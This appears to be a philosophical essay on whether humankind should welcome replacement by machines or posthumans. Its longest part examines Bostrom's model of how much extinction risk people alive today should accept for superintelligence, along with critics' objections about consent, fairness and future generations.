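Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks a museum should refuse to burn a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one. People who value the painting value that particular thing, not just the amount of beauty in it. They may also have a personal attachment to it. Cohen adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of always trying to shape them.

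Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which the paper appears, expresses the bias as a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets because it already exists. Replacing it is justified only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Say the painting is worth 100 and the extra weight is 30 per cent of a thing's value. The museum should then turn down a painting worth 120 but accept one worth 140. Cohen admits that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

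Cohen's bias would protect humankind from replacement by beings who lived slightly better lives. But the bias is not absolute, and successionists usually promise enormous improvements. If a machine civilization would be a thousand times as valuable as ours, giving ours an extra weight of 30 per cent would not be enough to outweigh the difference.

Bader also objects that the new painting, once it hangs in the museum, exists too and should get the extra weight. The painting worth 120 would then count for 156, more than the 130 of the one it replaced, so the curators should oppose the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. They also could not correct the mistake by exchanging the new painting for the one worth 140, since 140 is less than 156. In the same way, a mediocre machine civilization that had wrongly replaced humankind would be entitled to protection from being replaced by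 a better one.

Bader suggests that Cohen should not have treated existence as a source of extra value, and that existing things might instead have a status we must respect, much as people do. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers object-affecting conservatism, which resembles a person-affecting view applied to valuable objects. Either approach would fit humankind better than adding value for existence, because people who object to our replacement rarely do so because they have calculated that we are more valuable than our successors.

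Cohen applies the bias to anything that will exist whatever we choose, including things in the future. If machines were certain to replace us, the bias would favour them as much as us, and it would give us no reason to regret being replaced. It is a reason against succession only if we can choose whether succession happens.

### Williams and the human prejudice

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could side with humanity without any theory of its value. *The Human Prejudice* argues against Peter Singer and others who call a preference for human beings "speciesism". Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe, because there is no such point of view. He finds it "hardly surprising" that human beings are important to us, and thinks we need no further claim to favour them.

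This applies to the successor view as well. If somebody says that it is simply better for intelligence and culture to flourish, Williams would reply that this brings back the idea of cosmic importance. He adds that even if we could make sense of ranking species in this way, it is unclear why we should come first, since the variety of insects is at least as amazing as anything we have done. We care about intelligence and culture, but this is a human concern, so it cannot show that the universe would be better off without us.

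Williams also rejects the comparison with racism. Few racists have thought that "he's black" was a reason by itself, and when others demanded a justification, they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" needs no such support. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking about their mental powers. Williams adds that oppressed people can speak for themselves, whereas the only question about other animals is how we should treat them.

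A machine that could argue with us would undermine that last contrast. Williams anticipated a version of this problem when he imagined intelligent aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people want to collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters appeal to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give people special consideration because they are human.

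Williams then supposes that these fair-minded aliens study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. People who always defer to impartial judgement might have to agree. He writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

The aliens closely resemble Daniel Faggella's worthy successor, so they are a good test for anyone attracted to that idea. But the example does not refute impartial morality in general. A person can reject the idea of cosmic importance and still think that a machine's pain matters because it matters to the machine. Impartial principles might also forbid killing innocent people, however much good it would do. Williams says that the principles we share with the aliens might lead only to a non-aggression pact. *A Sensible Speciesism* (Grau 2016) defends him against further objections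 from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that species membership is arbitrary and that speciesism is more like racism than Williams allows. Even if being human matters morally, we would still have to work out how much.

### Would changed descendants count?

Suppose a thousand years from now our descendants live for centuries, think far faster than we do and have bodies we would hardly recognise. Nobody forced these changes on them, and they still raise children, tell jokes and study ancient Rome.

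Scheffler's argument gives us reason to welcome posthuman descendants, because they would carry on much of what we value. They might no longer need cancer research, but only because it had succeeded. Machines that cared about the same things we do could do much of the same, and might do it better than biological humans who had forgotten those things. Frick's argument would allow posthuman descendants if humanity is a continuing community, but perhaps not if it is a biological species.

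Cohen could accept slow changes as long as the same valuable thing survived them, as an old building can survive repairs. His idea of accepting some things as given counts against more ambitious redesign. He would object to machines replacing us, unless they were so much better that they outweighed his bias in favor of existing value.

Williams's argument is the least favourable to machines, since loyalty to one's species would mean siding with humans even against wise and kind machines. It does not rule out changing ourselves, because he thought people could reflect on their reactions and modify them. But he distrusted the hope of improving humanity until a "higher court" could approve of it, and thought this hope would end in self-deception or self-hatred. Transhumanists who want to be healthier or cleverer by their own standards do not need that approval.

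### Fukuyama, Kass and Agar

Other critics object to radical enhancement even if humanity would survive it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all humans share beneath their differences, which he called Factor X. If biotechnology changed that shared nature, some people might stop seeing others as their equals. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, thought that people who treat their own nature as raw material lose respect for what they have been given.

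Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguished dignity as moral status, which gives someone a claim to respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence, and argued that posthumans could have both kinds without taking away anyone else's dignity. Societies have already extended full moral status to people they once excluded, and could do so again. He answered Kass that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, which we are right to refuse.

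Bostrom is right that granting moral status to posthumans would leave no less of it for us. But Fukuyama also worried about how beings far more powerful than us would behave, and they could reject even a sound argument for equality. Existing societies protect weak people from strong ones under the same laws, but no two human beings differ as much as a human being and a superintelligence might. Kass could accept cures for cancer and dementia while objecting to the redesign of healthy people.

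The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a narrower objection in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but argues that radical enhancement would cut us off from experiences and relationships that give human lives meaning. In his view, some things are properly valuable to members of one species but not another. For example, a woman who became a thousand times more intelligent might no longer enjoy talking to her husband. This is a good reason for her to hesitate, but it would not apply to people who cared little about what they would lose, or whose friends were all changing with them.

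### Love of family, and when it becomes prejudice

A simpler argument against succession appeals to love of family. Almost nobody would let someone kill or sterilise their relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Some opponents of the successor view feel the same way about humankind. They grant that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but do not think they need one. They prefer their own kind, and object that successionists want them to disregard this preference altogether.

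People who argue for the continuation of humankind can accept a lot of change, and may be happy with gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. They contrast this with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas slowly become clever and virtuous, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas' virtue is little comfort to the chimpanzees. If human extinction were almost certain anyway, people who hold this view might still favour building a worthy successor.

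People who argue for the continuation of humankind often add that evolution has built a preference for our own kind into us. That is the weakest part of the argument, because evolution may also have given us a desire to hurt our enemies, which most of us try to overcome. A racist can also say that he prefers his own kind, so the argument needs a way to distinguish loyalty from prejudice.

Loyalty usually grows out of a relationship. A father has brought up his daughter, and she relies on him, whereas two strangers of the same race may have nothing in common but their skin colour. He can favour her without thinking she is better than other children, and he can accept that other fathers will favour theirs. Racists typically hold false beliefs about other races and demand privileges for their own that they would not grant to anyone else.

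People can prefer humankind without relying on false beliefs, and they can accept that conscious machines might prefer their own kind. It is less clear that a relationship with humankind supports this preference, because each of us has met only a tiny fraction of the eight billion people alive. A conscious robot that had cared for a woman for twenty years might have a better claim to her loyalty than a stranger on another continent. If loyalty depends on sharing a life, it could one day include some machines and exclude many humans.

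Even genuine loyalty has limits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education when a charity could do more good with the money, but he may not poison her rival for a scholarship. Similarly, people may decline to build their own replacements and may defend themselves against machines that attack them, but loyalty to humankind would not entitle anyone to torture or enslave a machine that could suffer. Williams himself warned that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence.

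Conflicts over survival are harder. Suppose a power station can supply either a hospital with a thousand patients or a computer running two thousand conscious minds, but not both. If a mother may save her own child before two strangers, perhaps we may save the patients. If the computer held a billion minds, most people would be less confident. Loyalty can justify giving some extra weight to our own side, but it would become prejudice if we treated the other side's lives as worth almost nothing.

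People loyal to humankind may also need protection from well-meaning people. If most people became enhanced, they might decide that having an unenhanced child was child abuse and forbid it. Humankind as we know it would then end without anyone being killed, even though not everyone had wanted it to end.

### Torres's charge of hostility to the species

Émile Torres thinks that many transhumanists and longtermists, who treat the far future as a moral priority, are hostile to the human species. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Most people who want to prevent human extinction want to prevent terminal extinction. Torres argues that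 the phrase "human extinction" means something different within the TESCREAL worldview. A person who cared only about final extinction could campaign against "human extinction" and still be content for every human to disappear, provided that posthumans took over.

This warning about language is fair, and it applies to Bostrom's broad use of "humanity". Torres (2025) makes a stronger accusation in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Torres writes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas transhumanists apparently want a new species to rule the world. "Digital eugenicists" would do away with biology altogether, by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to replace us.

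Some of the evidence for this is thin. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated but then answered yes, and said he would rather keep his body than be uploaded. More disturbingly, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports meeting many people in AI who believe it would be good to "wipe out people", and says some of them even think it unethical to have human babies. But Torres is relying on Lanier's recollections, which do not show how common such views are.

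Transhumanists can reply that voluntary change is not killing. Many eugenicists had people sterilised by force. Someone who takes a drug to improve her own memory does nothing comparable, even if her descendants and everyone else's eventually choose to become posthuman. People can also be indifferent to whether a species survives without being hostile to its members, just as a woman may not mind her family name dying out and still love everyone who has it.

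This is a good reply on behalf of Max More and Bostrom, who want people to choose for themselves, but it does not help anyone who would welcome machines that replaced people without their consent. Torres also denies that uploading would preserve the person who chose it. Torres argues that a self, unlike a program, cannot be copied, because if one of two copies died, you would be both alive and dead. If Torres is right, someone who uploads herself to live longer has agreed to her own death by mistake, and consent based on that false belief would be a poor defence. The argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

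Social pressure could also make consent less free than it looks. If enhanced workers took all the good jobs, many people would accept enhancement because they could not afford to refuse.

### What the public thinks about extinction

Psychologists have begun to ask ordinary people about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first surveyed 183 Americans, 78 per cent of whom thought human extinction would be bad. They then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people thought it was uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.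 Choosing the last two meant that they thought extinction was uniquely bad.

Schubert and his colleagues put this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Each person saw one of five versions. Between 78 and 92 per cent of each group gave the expected ranking, and the percentages below are shares of the participants who gave that ranking.

| Version of the question | Uniquely bad (Britain) | Uniquely bad (US) |
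|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant, except for sterility in the American sample. Oxford students, who saw two of the versions, gave similar results, with 37 per cent choosing extinction in the plain version and 77 per cent in the utopian one. By contrast, among people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking thought extinction was uniquely bad.

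Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder supports this, since it raised the figures a good deal without describing the future as good. The utopian version is harder to interpret because participants also read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not mention. Some may have been thinking of the happy lives that would never exist, as Bostrom would, and others of the things people had made and wanted to pass on, as Scheffler would. The sterility version resembles Scheffler's infertility story, but its low figures show only that many people thought 80 per cent sterility was already most of the disaster, not that they would take that news calmly.

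In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found similar attitudes in the United States and China. About 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. Only 6.5 per cent and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

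Participants thought extinction would be bad largely because it would destroy all human progress, betray a duty to protect future generations and cause pain to those who died. Machines that preserved human knowledge would partly address the concern about progress, and a peaceful succession would address the concern about pain. But most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would view peaceful replacement by machines.

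## The case for the people alive today

Many transhumanists want to become posthuman themselves, and want their families and friends to have the same chance. Max More hoped that the same individuals would keep living and improving indefinitely, and Bostrom called his 2008 defence of posthuman life *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. Anyone who thinks that several healthy centuries of life would be very good has an obvious reason to want them for herself. She will not get them if the technology arrives after her death, even if later generations benefit greatly.

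### A smooth transition, eighty years too late

In 2002, Bostrom observed that "many of us want very much not to die" and suggested that a desirable posthuman world might have to include as many as possible of the people now alive. If so, a transition to posthumanity that went perfectly but took eighty years would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive at the start would miss it. It would count as a shriek, his term for a posthuman future that realizes only a narrow part of what was desirable. He made exceptions for a breakthrough in life extension and for the widespread use of cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures when they die in the hope that doctors can later revive them.

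The conclusion follows only if "desirable" refers especially to present people, and Bostrom did not commit himself to that. On that reading, oddly, whether something was an existential catastrophe would depend on when one asked. A smooth transition in 2082 would be a disaster judged from 2002 and a triumph judged from 2080. But the remark identifies a real loss, which people who think about the very long term can easily overlook.

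For someone who wants intelligence to spread through the universe, a delay of eighty years is negligible, and the minds that spread need not be ours. People who want to minimize existential risk can accept even longer delays, since the astronomical waste argument implies that a small gain in safety is worth waiting millions of years. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks together. Otherwise, delay tends to raise the total, because a superintelligence could protect people from many of those other dangers. This comparison does not count deaths from old age.

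Someone who wants to live to see the posthuman world therefore has a reason to hurry that a patient person lacks. But unlike some successionists, she also has a reason to be cautious, because a machine's intelligence would not make up for its killing her.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how soon the people now alive should want superintelligence. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with advanced heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which nobody needs to play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, with about 170,000 people dying each day.

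He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect roughly 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the same annual risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, and if it never rose, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. (By Bostrom's 2008 definition, success would make posthumans of most people now alive.) Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

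(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold is much lower if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if x was below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for changes in the quality of life:

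x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's annual risk of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the annual risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If an annual risk of death never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The threshold is again 97 per cent if q₀ and q₁ are equal, 98.6 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good, and 99.7 per cent if it is ten times as good. Quality makes more difference when the extra life is short. With a gain of 20 years, doubling the quality raises the threshold from 33 to 67 per cent.

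People of different ages would also disagree less if the gain were larger. Suppose a student can expect 60 more years and her great-grandmother six. If both would get 1,400 years instead, the student could accept a risk of up to 95.7 per cent and her great-grandmother up to 99.6 per cent. If both would get only 20 extra years, those limits would fall to 25 and 77 per cent.

The threshold of 97 per cent comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, so it is less reckless than it sounds. A patient might reasonably accept a very dangerous operation if it was his only chance, but he would be foolish to have it today if a much better surgeon would be free next month.

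### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. If all years of life count equally, the delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the probability that an immediate launch would kill everyone and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

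If an immediate launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, though about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Each person's overall chance of reaching the long life is about 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with an immediate launch.

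The wait ends there because one more year would give each person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, while reducing the risk only from about 19 to 17 per cent, a relative improvement of a little less than 2.5 per cent in the chance of success. The two effects balance at the same level of risk whatever the original risk was. If the risk started at 80 per cent, people should wait 13.8 years, but they would still launch when it reached 19 per cent.

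In this model, people who repeated the calculation in nine years' time would not postpone the launch again, because the risk would already have fallen to the level at which further waiting does more harm than good.

Faster safety work does not always mean a longer wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and halves each year, people should wait 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If only 1 per cent of the risk disappears each year, they should launch at once despite the danger, because too many of them would die before the odds improved much.

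These delays depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same annual risk of death, one in forty, whether they are 8 or 88. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If we put 0.8 per cent into his formula instead of 2.5, the best delay in the example rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent. The right delay would be somewhat shorter than that, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But on Bostrom's own terms, they should probably still wait a good deal longer than his tables suggest.

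### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, so he discounts later years by 3 per cent annually. He also supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, so that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first row has no discounting, and each later row adds a complication to those in the rows above it.

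| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% annual discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more willing to wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away. The effect is much larger when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, a 3 per cent discount raises the best delay from zero to 29.1 years. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 612 years, too long for anyone now alive to see the end of it.

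When life afterwards is better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people also want the better life to begin sooner. In the 50 per cent example, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

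No life after the launch could be good enough to justify launching immediately regardless of the risk, because the more people want that life, the more they should want to maximize their chance of getting it. If the discount rate is 3 per cent and the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk is below about 34 per cent, even if that life would be infinitely good.

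Bostrom's formula makes a modest allowance for diminishing returns. He points out that few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them immediately. The formula values a life in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. By this measure, people would refuse the coin toss but accept any chance of death below about 40 per cent in return for doubling the years they have left. Most people would surely refuse a 35 per cent chance of dying today, however much it raised their life expectancy. If their reluctance is reasonable, they should be more cautious than in the last row of the table, where a starting risk of 50 per cent leads to a launch with a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

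### The old, the young and the worse off

People with different life expectancies would want very different delays, which an average obscures. In the simplest version of the 50 per cent example, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait only about four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the annual risk of death that success would give her, so she loses almost nothing by waiting for the first decade or two. If she thought only of herself, she might well prefer a delay that caused her great-grandmother's generation to miss out.

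People who evaluate public policies often give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom does not argue for this weighting, but he thinks anyone who accepts it has a reason to favour an earlier launch. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the sick and the old cannot wait for better odds. He gives no figures for how much shorter the delay should be.

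The old may not be worse off, though, because they have already had the long lives that the young might lose. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far. If we instead compare total lifespans, he thinks people now around 80 in rich countries may be worst off, since younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

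A more serious challenge comes from people who think that about seventy years is a full life and that years beyond it add little. On that view, the old have little to gain and the young have a lot to lose, so everyone should wait considerably longer. Bostrom suspects that people think this because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If a woman of 90 regained her health, and her friends regained theirs, it is hard to see why her next year should be worth less than a 30-year-old's. This argument is persuasive about the value of her life to her, but it does not settle whether she should have priority over a child whose life has barely started.

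### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Researchers cannot launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also considers when a delay would be most useful. He expects safety work to go fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence but before it is widely used, because researchers could then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, falls to 25 per cent for the next year, and is lower after that. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best choice in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which would nearly halve the risk that remains at that point.

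If people could also speed up the system's development, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come five years earlier, but the chance of extinction would be 26 per cent instead of 20 per cent. Anyone who gave great weight to future generations would think the added risk far outweighs the benefit of launching earlier.

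The plan also depends on people being able to stop once they have the system. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, so a developer that paused alone for 1.3 years might lose its lead before the pause ended. A government could impose a longer pause, but he worries that military projects would continue in secret, or that a temporary pause would become permanent. He compares this last danger to that of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

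Safety tests would help if the people in charge acted on the results. Bostrom considers a version of the same scenario in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. With testing, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. The tests could not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they would catch some of the worst systems.

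### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, setting aside the impersonal view and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and clumsy attempts to change the timing could backfire.

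In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for discussion, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In that version he calls it "plausible" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, but in the paper on his website he calls it "clear". "Plausible" is the better word because so much depends on the assumptions. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but put this off to future work that "might never get done".

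Bostrom's probability of doom is the probability that everyone dies, not the probability that a superintelligence has the wrong goals. He thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all humans alive, so the acceptable probability of building one could be even higher than 97 per cent.

### Surgery without consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom had never heard of the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

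A dying man could reply that he has not consented to a ban either, and that it might deprive him of centuries of life. But a ban leaves him with the illness he already has, whereas launching superintelligence exposes his healthy neighbours to a new danger. He is entitled to choose a risky operation for himself, but not for them. Bostrom's calculation might show that launching superintelligence is a good bet for the average person, but it does not show that anyone is entitled to do it.

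Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what Bostrom's calculation assumes. If you asked them what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd. It would be extraordinarily paternalistic to launch superintelligence on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, as an advocate of speed might argue. He does not dispute that a superintelligence with the right goals could extend life dramatically.

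His harshest criticism is of Bostrom's decision to set the impersonal view aside, which he calls a "deniability clause". He complains that it lets Bostrom present a case for speed and then deny that it is a recommendation when anyone objects. Other critics called the person-affecting view sociopathic and thought the paper should have made much clearer that its argument depended entirely on that view.

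Bostrom has told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and would not argue that it is correct. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where more plausible moral theories have more delegates. Philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without accepting it, and he pointed out he did the same for the impersonal view in his earlier papers. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared about everyone who might ever live.

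The charge of sociopathy is unfair. A person-affecting view gives equal weight to the interests of eight billion people, most of them strangers, and someone who holds it could devote her life to helping them. But Bostrom's reply justifies only conditional conclusions, and he does not always state them that way. He writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, when he has shown at most that it is appropriate if we ignore everyone who might live after us.

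### Who would get the extra years?

The calculation also assumes that everyone would share in the benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatment for ageing and the others lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. The threshold for the average person would still be high, at 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years and should not accept any risk of death to help the tenth. Bostrom acknowledges that some people and countries might benefit more than others, but treats most of these differences as outside the scope of the paper. In 2003 he made wide access a condition of achieving the transhumanist dream, and the calculation assumes that this condition will be met.

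A related objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom remarks that we can think of the probability of doom as the fraction of humanity we expect to die. If only expected years of life matter, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, provided survivors gain equally long lives in both cases. Killing nearly eight billion people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, since the killing would be certain to leave survivors who could have children.

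Bostrom replied that he did not intend the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that people can care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Someone might therefore prefer a gamble that gives everybody the same chance over a plan that selects most people to die. The certain killing could be worse in that respect, but this does not make the gamble attractive.

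Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Critics have imagined a small group using a superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever. The group would not need human labour, since machines would do all the work, but people have often enjoyed power over others for its own sake. The simple model excludes such outcomes, because in it a failed launch kills everyone and so has a value of zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery as bad as the good life would be good, the threshold would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

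### Children, and the world going on

Most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would benefit from an early launch but would rather wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have most of their lives ahead of them. He adds that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and so have a reason to prefer an earlier launch than they otherwise would. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

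That answer covers only people who already exist. Many people also want to have grandchildren, or want the world to continue after they die. Samuel Scheffler's infertility example suggests that this wish is deep. Bostrom's retort that everyone will die anyway does not address this wish, because people who die one at a time leave others to carry on what they cared about.

The people who have these wishes are alive now, so the wishes need not belong to the impersonal view, although Bostrom mentions concern for future generations as a preference that is not person-affecting. If it is good for someone to get what she most wants, a catastrophe that ended humankind would be bad for her in a way that an ordinary death would not. One can therefore count only the interests of existing people and still conclude that extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths. Bostrom's conclusion also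 requires assuming that existing people's interests consist in how long and how well they live.

One of Bostrom's readers considered what would happen if present people gave up a tenth of the life expectancy that the best selfish plan would provide, for the sake of those who come later. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the chance of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6.

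People who give nearly all the weight to the long-term future would wait even longer, but they might not wait forever. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other existential threats it could protect us from. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept much larger risks. This worried him because such people might respond to safer AI by launching it sooner.

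The case for speed is harder to accept if we imagine an earlier generation making the same calculation. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered 1,400 years of life at a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's simple model, they should have accepted, and if they had, we would probably not exist. On a person-affecting view, our never existing would have been no loss to us, but most of us are glad our ancestors never had the choice.

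### Other ways to live longer

The argument also depends on superintelligence extending life a great deal. If it added just 20 years, the best delay in the 50 per cent example would be 19.5 years instead of 9.4. But the exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, since raising it to a billion would shorten the best delay only to 9.1 years. Slow delivery of a cure for ageing would make less difference. Bostrom notes that new treatments must usually pass long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. If the cure took fifteen years to arrive after a successful launch, many old people would die before receiving it, but the average person would still gain enough to make the threshold about 96 per cent.

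Critics object more forcefully that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Researchers might slow ageing with ordinary medicine or more limited AI, and then people could wait for superintelligence without dying. Bostrom considers this possibility. He thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch, since most people now alive would live to benefit. In the scenario where superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, a cure for ageing that arrived before the launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he does not estimate how likely such a cure is, and readers who take the main tables at face value are in effect assuming there will be none.

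Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but says it has been slow so far. AI might speed it up even before anyone builds superintelligence, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He also thinks there is a decent chance that current cryonic methods preserve people well enough for later revival, though hardly anyone has chosen them. If everyone who died while waiting had an even chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay in the 50 per cent example would rise from 9.4 years to about 17.

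## Does more intelligence mean more value?

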